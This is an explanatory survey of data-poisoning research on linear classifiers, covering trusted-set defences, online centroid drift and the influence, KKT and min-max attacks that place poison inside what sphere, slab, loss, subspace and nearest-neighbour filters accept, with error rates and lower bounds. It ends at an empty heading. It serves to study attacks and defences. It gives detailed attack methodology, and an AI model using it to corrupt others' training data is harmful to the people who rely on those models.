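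### What trusted data costs

The trusted sets in these experiments were large. Wang and colleagues set aside 1,000 trusted images for each image task, compared with 8,000 for training, and 5,000 trusted film reviews, compared with 10,000 for training. Someone would have to check that many examples by hand or get them from a source attackers could not reach.

The number of trusted points needed to estimate the centroid accurately grows with the number of features. In the 10,000-feature Gaussian example, a centroid estimated from m trusted points is typically off by √(10,000/m). With 100 points the error is 10, whereas poison at ε = 0.03 can move the centroid by only about 6. A small trusted set may therefore give a less accurate centroid than a large, slightly poisoned one, although the trusted set's error is in a random direction rather than one the attacker chose.

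The slab requires even more trusted data because it depends on the direction between two centroids that are only 4 apart. With 1,000 trusted points per class, the estimated direction would typically be off by about 48 degrees. Reducing the error to 10 degrees would take about 40,000 points per class. A defender with that much clean data might prefer to train on it and ignore the public submissions.

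The trusted set can also contain poison. Wang and colleagues tested this with two attacks. The attacker adds copies of a point that pulls the centroid towards the origin to defeat the centroid-distance filter, and adds points that turn the line between the centroids as far as possible to defeat the slab. With 20 poison points for every 100 clean ones in the trusted set, the centroid-distance filter failed completely on the reviews and both image datasets. The slab could still achieve high accuracy on every dataset at some threshold.

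That result may overstate how well the slab works. A real defender must choose the threshold without seeing the test accuracy, and the attack on the trusted set was separate from the attack on the stream. Steinhardt and colleagues optimized both effects together, though with more poison, and defeated the slab and sphere combined. Other datasets can also have much less favourable geometry. In the 10,000-feature example, each centroid is 2 from the origin and a typical clean point is 100 from it. Two poison points per 100 clean ones, placed 100 from the origin on the side opposite the centroid, would move the estimated centroid to the origin. Doing this to both classes would leave the slab with no meaningful direction.

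Work on neural networks has found similar problems. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that many poisoning defenses assume a clean reference set and perform worse when it is contaminated. According to *SAGE* (2026), the earlier paper showed that five representative defenses collapse when less than 1% of the reference set is poison. It also found that none of five automatic methods could select clean images precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. These defenses use their reference data for more than computing two averages, so the 1% figure does not apply to centroid filters. *SAGE* proposes using a small verified set of both clean and known poisoned examples. Another option is to replace the ordinary average with a robust estimator, which limits how far poison can move a centroid.

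### When trusted data goes out of date

Spam and network traffic change over time, so a filter built from old examples will start to delete legitimate new ones. The centroid can be updated with recent points that passed the filter, but an attacker can then move it gradually. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies this attack on a detector with one centroid and a fixed radius. The attacker places each new point at the edge of the current sphere, toward an input that the filter should reject.

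If the detector starts with n points and keeps everything it accepts, i attack points can move the centroid by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If it keeps only n points and discards old ones at random, the expected movement is i/n radii. With n = 10,000, moving the centroid by three radii takes at least 191,000 attack points in the first case but about 30,000 in the second. A detector that discards old data can follow legitimate changes, but it is much easier to mislead.

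These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν and the detector accepts all the clean points, the clean points pull the centroid back. In Kloft and Laskov's model, the average displacement then levels off at ν/(1 − ν) radii, so prolonging the attack beyond that point gains nothing. In the balanced example with all the poison in one class, this limit is 2ε radii, the same shift as for a filter fitted once.

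The balance fails if the shifted sphere starts to reject clean points, because fewer of them remain to pull the centroid back. The first table suggests this could happen quickly with many features and a fixed radius. Kloft and Laskov therefore also consider a defender who stops updating when the false-alarm rate gets too high, and find that this greatly reduces what the attacker can achieve. However, the defender needs recent examples known to be clean to measure that rate.

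## Placing poison inside the region the filters accept

An attacker who supplies only a few percent of the training data can't move the centroids far, so the better plan is to find the most damaging points that the filters will keep. Koh and colleagues studied this plan with at most 3 poison points per 100 clean ones, against a defender who fits every filter on the poisoned data.

### The attacker's problem

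Write F(C ∪ P) for the region a filter permits after the defender fits it on the clean data C and the poison P together. The attacker chooses εn poison points to

maximize the test error of θ̂,

where θ̂ minimizes the regularized training loss on the points of C ∪ P that lie in F(C ∪ P).

Choosing where to place the poison is a two-level optimization problem, because the attacker's search for poison points contains the learner's search for weights. Moving one poison point can change the region the filters accept, the clean points they keep and the trained weights.

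The one-feature example from the first section shows how difficult this can be. It has 100 clean points at 1 and −1 and no filter, and the attacker adds one point at position x with label −1. For x below 100, the trained weight is 1 and the clean loss is zero. Just beyond 100, the weight jumps to about −0.01 and the average clean loss to about 1.01. Moving the point farther out then reduces the loss slightly, to 1.005 at x = 200. An attacker who starts at x = 50 and tries small moves sees no change in either direction, and so has no indication that a successful attack lies beyond 100.

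Koh and colleagues make two simplifications. They assume that the filter deletes no clean points, so the learner trains on all of C ∪ P as long as the poison passes. They also replace the 0/1 test error with the hinge loss on the test set, which changes continuously with the weights. The problem becomes

maximize the test hinge loss of θ̂, with every poison point in F(C ∪ P),

where θ̂ minimizes the regularized training loss on C ∪ P.

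The assumption about clean points is a large one. On Enron, a filter that removes 5% of each class deletes about 213 emails. If all 124 poison emails pass, the deleted emails are all clean, and they outnumber the poison. But the researchers use the assumption only to choose the poison. They measure the damage after the defender has deleted those clean emails, so the reported error rates don't depend on the assumption.

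Even the simplified problem remains very hard to solve exactly, despite recent work. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) reports that commercial solvers reach the optimum only with a single poison point and at most two features of each type. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues write every gradient step of training and the final test as one optimization problem. Solving it exactly gives the worst possible attack, but they could do this only for small linear models.

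*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) separates finding a good attack from proving that it is the best. With no filter, a local search lowered accuracy by as much as 29 percentage points on one of eight datasets, and it took less than a second on average on seven of them. Proving that no attack could do more damage remained difficult even with an hour of computation per problem, although the reformulation gave much tighter upper limits. The error rates of the 2018 attacks are therefore best read as lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

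Finding an exact solution is hard for defenders too. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) proved in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* that fitting even a one-class SVM that tolerates no errors is NP-complete when some of the points are adversarial outliers.

### The five filters

Koh and colleagues tested their attacks against the sphere, the slab and three other filters. Each filter scores every training point and deletes the highest-scoring 5% of each class.

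| Filter | Score of a training point | What the defender fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Distance to the centroid of its labelled class | Two centroids |
| Slab | Displacement from that centroid along the line between the centroids | Two centroids |
| Loss | Hinge loss under a classifier trained on all the data, without filtering | One weight vector |
| Subspace (SVD) | Distance to a low-dimensional subspace that lies close to most of the data | A set of directions |
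| Nearest neighbour (k-NN) | Distance to the fifth nearest training point | The whole training set |

Like the slab, the loss filter uses a single direction, but it learns this direction from the data. The subspace filter assumes that clean data lie close to a few directions and that poison lies farther from them. It finds the directions with a singular value decomposition and keeps the fewest needed to account for 95% of the data's total squared length.

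Since the attacker doesn't know which filter the defender will run, Koh and colleagues judge an attack by its result against the filter that stops it best. The poison must also stay within each dataset's limits on pixel values or word counts.

### Constraints for two filters, concentration for the rest

The sphere and slab depend on averages over a whole class, so the attacker can treat both as nearly fixed limits and search only among points that satisfy them.

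The other three filters respond much more strongly to small groups of points. The attacker can exploit this with a concentrated attack, which puts all the poison at a few locations so that each poison point has others near it. Koh and colleagues say that this division of the filters is neither precise nor rigorous, but concentration helps the attacker against each of the three.

- **Nearest neighbour.** If six poison points share a location, each has five neighbours at distance zero. The filter gives them the lowest possible score, however far they lie from the clean data.
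- **Subspace.** Return to the Gaussian example with 10,000 features and 10,000 clean points, and put 300 poison points together about 100 units out in one direction. Their squared components in that direction add up to 3 million, compared with about 10,000 for the clean data. The fitted subspace will include the direction, so the poison lies almost inside it.
- **Loss.** In the one-feature example, a single point at x = 40 with label −1 cannot move the trained weight away from 1. It has a loss of 41, and the filter deletes it. Three copies outweigh the clean data and move the weight to −0.025. They then have zero loss, while every clean point has a loss of 1.025, so the filter deletes only clean points.

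The subspace example also shows that detection depends heavily on how a defender uses the same evidence. A defender who looked for directions of unusually high variance would notice the cluster, but the subspace filter treats those directions as normal.

In Koh and colleagues' experiments with an attack based on gradient steps, the nearest-neighbour and subspace filters contributed almost nothing to the defence. The loss filter lowered the error on Enron by a few percentage points. Concentration makes a low loss more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the researchers concede that evading this filter by concentration alone depends partly on luck.

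### Why two locations are enough

Concentrating the poisoned points doesn't weaken the best attack on a two-class SVM if the filter is fixed and its permitted region is convex for each label. Koh and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, whatever weights an attack produces, another attack with no more poison can produce the same weights from at most one location per class.

To see why, suppose that some set of permitted poison points makes the SVM learn the weights θ̂. The SVM minimizes (λ/2)‖θ‖² plus the total hinge loss. The penalty ensures that there is only one minimum, and it lies where the gradients cancel:

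λθ̂ + (sum of the clean gradients) + (sum of the poison gradients) = 0.

Any other poison set with the same gradient sum at θ̂ will therefore produce the same weights. The attacker can construct one as follows.

1. Discard every poison point whose margin under θ̂ is above 1. Such a point has zero loss and zero gradient, so it has no effect on the minimum.
2. Take the remaining positive points, x₁ to x_m, and suppose for now that their margins are all below 1. These points are active. Each contributes −x to the gradient, so together they contribute −(x₁ + … + x_m).
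3. Replace them with m copies of their mean. The copies have the same sum. They are also active, because the margin is linear in x, so the margin of the mean is the mean of the margins and must be below 1.
4. Check the filter. The permitted region for positive points is convex, so it contains the mean.
5. Do the same for the negative points.

The hinge loss has a corner at a margin of exactly 1, so a point with that margin may contribute any fraction of −yx to the subgradient. The attacker then needs a weighted mean and possibly a fractional number of copies.

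For example, the points (0, 2) and (1, −1), both labelled +1, pass the sphere and slab filters in the two-dimensional example. If the trained weights are (0.5, 0.3), the margins are 0.6 and 0.2, so both points are active and their features add up to (1, 1). Two copies of (0.5, 0.5) also add up to (1, 1), and each has a margin of 0.4, so replacing the original points with these copies gives the same trained weights. If the trained weights were (0.5, 0.6), the point (0, 2) would have a margin of 1.2 and contribute nothing, so the attacker would discard it and keep one copy of (1, −1).

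The proof assumes that the penalty's strength does not depend on the number of training points. The SVM in the experiments averages its loss over those points, so discarding inactive points changes the penalty's relative strength by at most 3% at ε = 0.03.

The assumption of a fixed filter also matters less than it might seem. If all the poison in a class is active, the replacement has the same number of points and the same mean, so the estimated centroid does not move. Once fitted, the sphere, slab, loss and subspace filters each accept a convex region. The nearest-neighbour region is not convex, but any group of six copies of a point passes that filter.

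### Other losses and more classes

The general theorem covers any loss of the form c(−y⟨θ, x⟩), where c is increasing, convex and twice differentiable and the ratio c″/c′ never increases, as in logistic regression. Under such a loss, every point affects the gradient, and points with low margins affect it more, so the replacement is a weighted mean. The condition on c″/c′ ensures that the attacker never needs more copies than there were original points.

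With logistic regression and weights (0.5, 0.3), the replacement for (0, 2) and (1, −1) is about 1.98 copies of (0.56, 0.32), but an attacker can only submit whole training points. Costa and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore doesn't justify considering only two locations when the attacker must add an exact whole number of points with prescribed labels. Rounding the number of copies should make little difference with 124 poison emails, but it could matter with only two or three.

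For an SVM with k classes, the attacker needs at most k(k − 1) locations for the poisoned points. Each active point raises the score of its labelled class and lowers the score of the wrong class that currently scores highest. The attacker can average points that share both classes into one location, and there are k(k − 1) ordered pairs of classes. This gives 2 locations for two classes and 90 for the ten handwritten digits.

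The theorem also makes attacks much cheaper to compute. On Enron at ε = 0.03, the attacker can optimize two points instead of 124.

### Would deleting duplicates help?

If a defender deletes repeated points, Koh and colleagues say the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy, so that the copies are no longer identical but stay close together.

In the Gaussian example with 10,000 features, suppose the attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature of each copy. The copies are then about 14 apart, while two clean points are typically about 141 apart, so the group is still very dense by the measure a nearest-neighbour filter uses. The noise increases a copy's distance from the centroid only from 100 to about 100.5, and the attacker can offset this by placing the copies slightly closer to the centroid before adding the noise.

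The defender could also delete near-duplicates. Such a filter is not among the five in the study, and on email it would probably delete genuine mass mailings too.

### Turning fractional word counts into documents

The search for poison moves points in small steps, so on text it produces fractional word counts. Koh and colleagues follow the 2017 paper in rounding these counts at random. A count of 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7. The average stays at 2.3, so for any fixed weights the document's expected score does not change.

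Rounding adds variance, which changes the point's expected distance from the centroid. A count of 0.1 has a square of 0.01. After rounding, it is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its expected square is 0.1, ten times as large. Steinhardt and colleagues dealt with this by using a smaller radius when they searched for poison, which also ruled out some useful attacks.

The 2018 method limits the expected squared distance after rounding. Let x̂ be the rounded document and f(xᵢ) the expected square of its i-th count. The constraint is

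E‖x̂ − μ_y‖² = Σ f(xᵢ) − 2⟨x, μ_y⟩ + ‖μ_y‖² ≤ r_y².

The function f equals x² at whole numbers and follows straight lines between them. It is the largest of the linear functions x, 3x − 2, 5x − 6 and so on, so a linear program can express the constraint. The resulting linear-programming relaxation limits only an average, so some roundings can still land outside the sphere.

In the earlier example with 10,000 rare words, the sphere had a radius of 10. A document with 0.1 of every word passed the filter, but rounding it produced a document at a distance of about 32. The relaxation rejects this fractional document. For counts between 0 and 1, f(x) is x, so if the words' average counts are close to zero, the new constraint limits the sum of the counts to 100. The fractional document's counts add up to 1,000. A real document inside the sphere could contain at most 100 of these words, which matches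 the new limit, so in this example the attacker no longer plans for poison that rounding would move outside the sphere.

Rounding also scatters the copies. Suppose the attacker chooses a document with 0.1 of each of 1,000 words. Each rounding contains about 100 words, but two roundings share only about 10. They are about 13 apart, although each is only 10 from the centroid. To make the poison somewhat more concentrated, Koh and colleagues round fewer documents and submit each result two or three times. This alone does not satisfy the nearest-neighbour filter, since each copy of a document submitted three times has only two neighbours at distance zero. The relaxation also helps, because its solutions tend to be close to whole numbers, so their roundings vary less.

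Rounding explains most of the loss filter's success on Enron. If rounding happens to turn a count of 0.01 into 1 and the classifier gives that word a large weight, the document can then have a high loss.

On Enron, removing the linear-programming relaxation from the gradient-based attack lowered the test error it caused by a few percentage points. A version that also spread its poison over many locations and used the unsmoothed hinge loss never raised the error above 10%, about half of what the full attack reached.

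### Refitting the filter during the attack

The constraints on the poison depend on centroids that the poison itself can move. Koh and colleagues handle this by alternating between two operations. They fit the filter on the clean data and search for the best poison while holding the filter fixed. Then they refit the filter on the clean data and the new poison, search again, and repeat until the poison stops changing. (Their general pseudocode refits on the poison alone, apparently by mistake, since the text and the detailed algorithm use both.)

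This works as long as the new poison still passes the filters after each refit, which is likely when ε is small. In the two-dimensional example, if all the poison sits at the permitted corner (0, √5) with a positive label and ε = 0.03, the line between the centroids turns by only about 2 degrees.

On Enron at ε = 0.03, the attack reached a test error of 18.3% with the filter held fixed. Refitting the filter raised this to 21% according to the text and 23% according to a figure caption. Koh and colleagues explain that the gain is small because refitting works mainly by turning the slab. It can therefore add at most the error that the slab prevents, which on Enron is only a few percentage points.

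Refitting matters more when there is more poison. On MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3, the attack increased test error by 7.5 percentage points with refitting and by 1.1 without it. Both are far below the 39 points the 2017 semidefinite attack achieved. The researchers suggest that they may have chosen poor step sizes or starting points, or that alternating searches and gradient steps may be unsuited to such a high fraction of poison.

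Because they were interested in small fractions of poisoned data, they stopped refitting in their later experiments. The attacker there fits the sphere and slab once, on the clean data, while the defender still fits every filter on the full mixture.

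## Three optimization attacks and what they achieved

Koh and colleagues developed three approximate methods for finding the most damaging places to put poison within a fixed permitted region. The influence attack moves the poison in small steps that raise the test loss. The KKT attack starts from a bad classifier that the attacker wants the defender to learn, and computes which poison would produce it. The min-max attack modifies the 2017 candidate attack so that the learner can fit the poison.

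### The influence attack

The influence attack takes as input the clean data, the test set, the learner's loss and penalty, the permitted region and a step size. Labels cannot change gradually, so the attacker fixes them at the start and moves only the features. One positive and one negative location are enough, by the two-location theorem. The attacker also fixes the number of copies at each location, giving more to the rarer class. About 30% of Enron training emails are spam, so about 87 of the 124 poison emails are labeled spam.

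Each round has four steps.

1. Train on the clean data and the current poison to get θ̂.
2. Estimate how the test loss would change if each poison location moved slightly.
3. Move each location in the direction that raises the test loss fastest.
4. If a location has left the permitted region, replace it with the nearest permitted point.

The second step is the difficult one, because the poison affects the test loss only through the trained weights. Koh and colleagues use a formula from earlier work on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model responds to small changes in its training data. Up to a constant factor, the gradient of the test loss with respect to a poison location x̃ with label ỹ is

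−gᵀ H⁻¹ ∂²ℓ(θ̂; x̃, ỹ)/∂θ∂x̃.

Here g is the gradient of the test loss with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, which measures how sharply the objective curves in each direction. The last factor measures how moving the poisoned point changes the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. For a hinge-loss point with a margin below 1, that gradient is −ỹx̃, and the expression reduces to ỹH⁻¹g. Poisoned points with positive labels therefore move along H⁻¹g, and those with negative labels move in the opposite direction.

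The hinge loss consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero except at the corner. H then contains only the penalty term λI, and the formula treats every direction as equally easy to change, whatever the clean data look like. The gradient also vanishes for any poison point with a margin above 1. To avoid getting stuck, the attacker replaces the hinge loss during the search with a smooth version,

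δ log(1 + exp((1 − m)/δ)),

where m is the margin and δ is a small constant. Clean points with margins near 1 now add curvature to H, so the formula takes their resistance into account.

This calculation takes a lot of computation because H is large, with about 26 million entries on Enron and 8 billion on IMDB. The researchers avoid building H by using a conjugate gradient solver, which needs only products of H with vectors, but every round still involves retraining, a solve and a projection. They found the attack too slow to run on IMDB. Like the 2017 gradient baseline, it can get stuck in a local optimum.

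### How the attacker finds decoy parameters

The KKT and min-max attacks avoid the difficult derivative by first choosing decoy parameters, a weight vector θ_d with high test error but low loss on the clean training data. The clean loss must be low because a few poison points cannot make the learner choose weights that fit the clean data badly.

1. Train on the clean data to get θ_c.
2. Take the test points whose loss under θ_c is at least some threshold γ, flip their labels, and make r copies of each.
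3. Train on the clean data plus these flipped copies. The resulting weights are θ_d.

The defender never sees the flipped copies. The attacker uses them only to find θ_d, so they don't count towards the εn poison points and don't have to pass any filter.

Training on flipped test points should raise the test error. The clean loss stays under control because θ_d minimizes the loss on the combined set. Ignoring the penalty, this gives

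average clean loss of θ_d ≤ average clean loss of θ_c + (number of flipped copies / n) × (average loss of θ_c on them).

The last average is low if θ_c already has trouble with the selected points. A test point with a margin of −0.5 has a loss of 1.5 under its true label and only 0.5 after flipping. If all the flipped copies had that loss and numbered a tenth of the clean data, the decoy's clean loss would exceed that of θ_c by at most 0.05. (The paper's description of its experiments selects points by the loss of the flipped label instead, which doesn't fit this argument.)

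For Enron, the researchers combined nine values of r, from 1 to 33, with 11 thresholds to get 99 decoys. With 1,035 test emails, each decoy used between roughly 470 and 32,000 flipped copies, compared with 4,137 clean emails. The inequality provides little information at the upper end of that range, so the researchers compared the decoys directly. They dropped any decoy that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, which left 48. The same procedure left 18 decoys for IMDB. They then ran the attack on every remaining decoy and kept the most damaging result.

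### The KKT attack

The KKT attack takes its name from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which characterize the minimum of an optimization problem. For an SVM the relevant condition is the one behind the two-location theorem: at the trained weights, the gradients from the penalty, the clean data and the poison add up to zero. The attacker sets the trained weights to θ_d and solves for the poison, by choosing locations x₊ and x₋ that

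minimize ‖g_c + λθ_d − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖².

Here g_c is the average gradient on the clean data at θ_d, and ε₊ and ε₋ are the poisoned fractions for the two labels, which add up to ε. Both locations must pass the filters and have margins of at most 1 under θ_d, so ⟨θ_d, x₊⟩ ≤ 1 and −⟨θ_d, x₋⟩ ≤ 1, because the hinge loss has zero gradient at larger margins. In the paper, the second constraint has x₊ in place of x₋, evidently by mistake. The paper's penalty term should also be multiplied by 1 + ε, because the SVM averages its loss over the clean and poisoned data together, but the difference is small at ε = 0.03.

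If the minimum is zero, the learner learns θ_d exactly. For fixed ε₊ and ε₋ the problem is convex, so standard software finds the best locations without retraining the classifier. The attacker tries seven splits between the labels, from all positive to all negative, and so solves 336 convex problems for the 48 decoys on Enron.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, with all the clean points at their centroids, both filters fixed, ε = 0.03 and λ = 0.1, the SVM learns (0.5, 0) without poison. Suppose the decoy is (0.5, 0.5), which turns the decision boundary by 45 degrees. The clean points still have margins of exactly 1 and exert no pull on the second weight. To hold that weight at 0.5 against the penalty, the poison must supply a pull of 1.03 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0515. If all the poison is positive and sits at (0, x₂), its pull is 0.03x₂, so x₂ must be about 1.72. The point (0, 1.72) passes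 both filters and its margin of 0.86 is below 1, so the SVM learns the decoy exactly.

Poison at the corner of the permitted region, (0, 2.24), would do less damage. Once the second weight reached 0.45, the poison would have a margin of 1 and would stop pushing that weight higher. The most extreme permitted point is therefore not always the best one for the attacker. The attacker cannot achieve a decoy of (0.5, 0.8), because it would require poison at a height of 2.75, which is outside the sphere.

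Knowing the intended weights, θ_d, in advance also helps the attacker get past the loss filter. That filter depends on a classifier trained on the poisoned data, and a successful attack changes that classifier a great deal. If the attack works, the classifier's weights will be close to θ_d, so the attacker can require every poison point to have a low loss under θ_d. The influence attack has no such target and relies only on concentrating its poison points.

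The KKT attack depends on its decoys, but the procedure that generates them ignores the filters, so it may produce decoys that no permitted poison can reach. This was not always a problem in the experiments, because aiming for a more damaging decoy and missing sometimes did more harm than reaching a less damaging one. The attack also tries a grid of ways to split the poison between locations, which limits it to problems with few classes. Dividing the poison into sixths gives seven options for two locations but about 870 million for the 90 locations that a ten-class SVM may require.

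### The min-max attack

The min-max attack stores the worst permitted point in each round, as Algorithm 1 does, but rules out points that the learner could not fit, which were the weakness of the 2017 candidate attack. Such points also have a high loss, which exposes them to the loss filter. To exclude them, Koh and colleagues add a cap on the loss under the decoy parameters,

ℓ(θ_d; x, y) ≤ τ,

with τ = 0.25 throughout. Each stored point now has a high loss under the current weights but a low loss under θ_d, so it draws the learner towards θ_d. For an SVM the cap means a margin of at least 0.75 under θ_d. This is a linear constraint, so the search in each round remains convex.

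In the two-dimensional example, the 2017 candidate attack put half its poison at (0, √5) and half at (0, −√5), all labelled positive, so their effects cancelled. The cap prevents this by excluding positive points at the lower corner, which have a loss of 2.1 under the decoy (0.5, 0.5). With λ = 0.1 as before, the capped attack places its poison at (0, 1.5) with a positive label or (0, −1.5) with a negative one. Both raise the second weight, and the SVM ends up at about (0.5, 0.44), close to the decoy.

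The algorithm also chooses each point's label, so it needs no grid of label splits and extends easily to many classes. It can handle a permitted region that is not convex, as long as the attacker can find the worst point in it. Its weakness is that it uses training loss in place of test loss, so an attacker who wants errors on one sender's emails could not use it without modification, whereas the influence and KKT attacks would need no changes.

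### Error rates and running times

The table gives test error at ε = 0.03 when the attacker fits its filters once, on the clean data. Each error is for the filter, out of five, that worked best against the attack. The times are how long each attack took to reach 17% error on Enron against the sphere filter.

| Attack | Enron (2.9% without poison) | IMDB (11.9% without poison) | Time to 17% error on Enron |
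|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | not run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

On Enron, 124 added emails made the classifier misclassify about 215 more of the 1,035 test emails. The KKT attack was more than 600 times as fast as the influence attack, even though only the influence attack used a graphics processor. The min-max time covers a single decoy, which already gave 23.0% error.

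KKT and min-max differ by about 12 test emails on Enron, and random rounding makes the results vary from run to run, so the ranking of these two attacks is uncertain. The influence attack reaches the 21% or 23% mentioned earlier if it refits its filters as it runs, so part of its disadvantage in the table comes from the common setting.

Decoys made the largest difference to the min-max attack. Without them, the loss filter held it to 10.0% on Enron, even with the improved rounding and repeated points. None of the earlier attacks the researchers tried could evade the filters. An attack that adds test points with flipped labels was much less effective than the new ones. They concluded that when a filter is in use, an attacker seems to need control over the features to do much damage with few points.

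For the image datasets, Koh and colleagues report results only for the influence attack, with refitting. At ε = 0.03, the attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7. They ran the other two attacks only on the text datasets because those were more vulnerable.

The min-max attack also worked on the full MNIST set of ten digits, where 3% poison means 1,800 extra images. The error rose from 7.5% to 15.2% with the sphere filter and to 13.7% with the loss filter. So safety on one pair of digits does not extend to the whole set, although the ten-class classifier was also trained differently and had no explicit penalty on its weights.

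All these figures favour the attacker because the attacks use the test set to build decoys, choose step sizes and select the best result, and the researchers then measure error on the same set. An attacker without the test set would have to use other emails from the same source and would probably do somewhat worse, but the paper does not measure how much worse.

### When the defender's training differs from the attacker's model

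In practice, an attacker may not know exactly how the defender trains. Koh and colleagues tested this case on Enron by preparing the poison for one SVM and having the defender train a different classifier.

They first varied the penalty λ from 0.009 to 0.9 while the attacker assumed 0.09. With the sphere filter, stronger regularization generally raised test error. At λ = 0.009, error under the influence attack fell below 10%, while error under the min-max attack still reached 22%. The sphere filter does not depend on the trained weights, so it removes the same points at every λ, and the change in error must come from how the classifier responds to the same poison.

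Regularization helps the attacker even though it limits how far any one point can move the model. Koh and colleagues explain that a heavily regularized classifier is less able to fit both the poison and the clean data, and its test error rises if it fits the clean data poorly.

The earlier Gaussian example shows one way this can happen. It has 10,000 features and fixed filters, and 3% positive poison lies 100 units out in one perpendicular direction. A weakly penalized SVM can fit that poison with a weight of only 0.01 and is barely affected. With a very strong penalty, the weights are so small that no point reaches a margin of 1. Every point then pulls on the weights, which become proportional to the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ from the first section. The poison's pull is about 3 in its direction, compared with 2 from the clean data along the useful direction. With a large clean sample, the error on new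 points would be about 13%, compared with 2.3% for the best classifier.

Stronger regularization can also help the defender by making the loss filter more effective. Poison that fits well at λ = 0.09 may have a high loss at λ = 0.9, and the filter will then delete it. The min-max attack was a partial exception, since it at first became more effective as λ rose above 0.09. The researchers suspect that its fixed cap of 0.25 left more room for error than the KKT attack's threshold, which they set from quantiles of the loss.

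They suggest that defenders might use less regularization. They also infer that the attacks do not exploit overfitting, because if they did, more regularization would have reduced the damage. That inference is reasonable for Enron but may not hold for Dogfish, where the unfiltered attacks in the 2023 vulnerability study raised test error far more than training error.

Two further tests changed the training procedure. In one, the defender made a single pass over the data with stochastic gradient descent instead of finding the exact minimum, and in the other, the defender replaced hinge loss with logistic loss. All three attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter, which greatly reduced the damage. An attacker can limit this loss of effectiveness by choosing poison with a lower loss under the decoy. Overall, the min-max attack was the most robust to such mismatches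 and the influence attack was the least.

### Steering the learner to a chosen model

The KKT attack can target any weights the attacker chooses, but it doesn't guarantee getting close to them. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) proposed an attack with this guarantee in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. It takes the clean data, the loss and the target weights θ\*, and adds poisoned points one at a time.

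1. Train on the clean data and the poison so far to get θ_t.
2. Find the point (x, y) that maximizes ℓ(θ_t; x, y) − ℓ(θ\*; x, y).
3. Add that point to the poison and repeat.

Like the min-max attack, this method looks for points that the current model fits badly and the target model fits well. It subtracts the target's loss from the current model's loss, rather than capping the target's loss as the min-max attack does. The attacker can stop at any time, whereas the KKT attack must start again if the number of poison points changes.

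The guarantee concerns the largest loss difference found in the second step, which Suya and colleagues use as a measure of distance from the target. Their theorem states that within T steps this distance falls to at most

(α(T) + E)/(γT).

Here E is how much worse the target is than the clean model on the clean data, and γ is a positive constant that depends on the target and the penalty. α(T) is the regret of an online learner, the same quantity that made the 2017 bound and attack converge. It grows only logarithmically when the loss has a bounded slope and the penalty is strongly convex, as for an SVM with bounded features, so the distance shrinks in proportion to (log T)/T. The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, 1/√T. The proof also includes the difference in penalties in E, although the printed theorem omits it.

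Term E supports searching for decoys with low clean loss. Suya and colleagues improved that search by updating the model used to select high-loss points. For a target with about 15% error on MNIST-1-7, the improved search lowered total clean loss from 5,428 to 4,642 and the number of poison points needed from 6,762 to 3,206.

The same paper gives a lower limit on the number of poison points any attack needs to produce a given target classifier θ\*. The learner chooses θ\* only if no rival θ has a lower total training loss, including the penalty. Let A(θ) be how much higher the target's loss is than the rival's on the clean data, and let B(θ) be the most that a single poison point can reduce this gap. The attacker then needs at least A(θ)/B(θ) points. Every rival gives a valid limit, so the researchers compute it for all the intermediate classifiers their attack produces and report the highest.

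In the two-dimensional example with 200 clean points, λ = 0.1 and target (0.5, 0.5), suppose the attacker uses only poison that passes both filters. The target has the same clean loss as the rival (0.5, 0) but a higher penalty, so A = 2.5. Each poison point can make the target's loss lower than the rival's by at most B = 0.99, so the attacker needs at least three points. Comparing the target with closer rivals raises the lower bound on the number of points to 5.13, so the attacker needs at least six. Six are enough, because the KKT solution uses exactly six copies of a point at (0, 1.72).

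Suya and colleagues compared their attack with KKT on the same targets, without filters. The table shows test error for each attack with the same number of poison points. The lower limits are for the models their attack produced, and the researchers could not compute valid limits for logistic regression.

| Dataset and model | Intended error | Poison points | Lower limit | Error from KKT | Error from Suya and colleagues |
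|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7, SVM | 10% | 5,458 | 3,850 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| MNIST-1-7, SVM | 15% | 6,192 | 4,904 | 17.3% | 14.1% |
| Dogfish, SVM | 30% | 169 | 83 | 28.2% | 28.3% |
| MNIST-1-7, logistic | 15% | 3,907 | – | 2.9% | 12.9% |
| Dogfish, logistic | 30% | 181 | – | 0.5% | 27.5% |

The new attack and KKT did similar damage to SVMs, though KKT did more in one case. For logistic regression, KKT's optimization problem is not convex, and the attack mostly failed. On Dogfish, KKT left the classifier slightly more accurate than without poison. The new attack also did better when the goal was to misclassify one group of people in the Adult census data. In one logistic regression case, it reduced accuracy on the group from 100% to 0.5%, while KKT reduced it only to 95.8%.

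The new attack also outperformed the 2017 min-max attack without decoys on an unfiltered MNIST-1-7 SVM. At ε = 0.3, the new attack caused 15.7% error and the min-max attack caused 7.1%. This comparison does not include the stronger 2018 version of the min-max attack.

MNIST-1-7 is also hard to poison. Even without a filter, reaching the 10% target in the table took poison equal to 42% of the clean data. Better targets can reduce this to about 19%, so the lower limit for one target does not limit how few points an attacker could use to cause the same error through another. A certificate, by contrast, covers every model the learner might adopt. Suya and colleagues tested no defenses, but they point out that a defense could raise the number of points an attacker needs by restricting the search in the second step. The sphere and slab filters would do this by lowering B(θ).

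### How the attacks compare with the 2017 certificates

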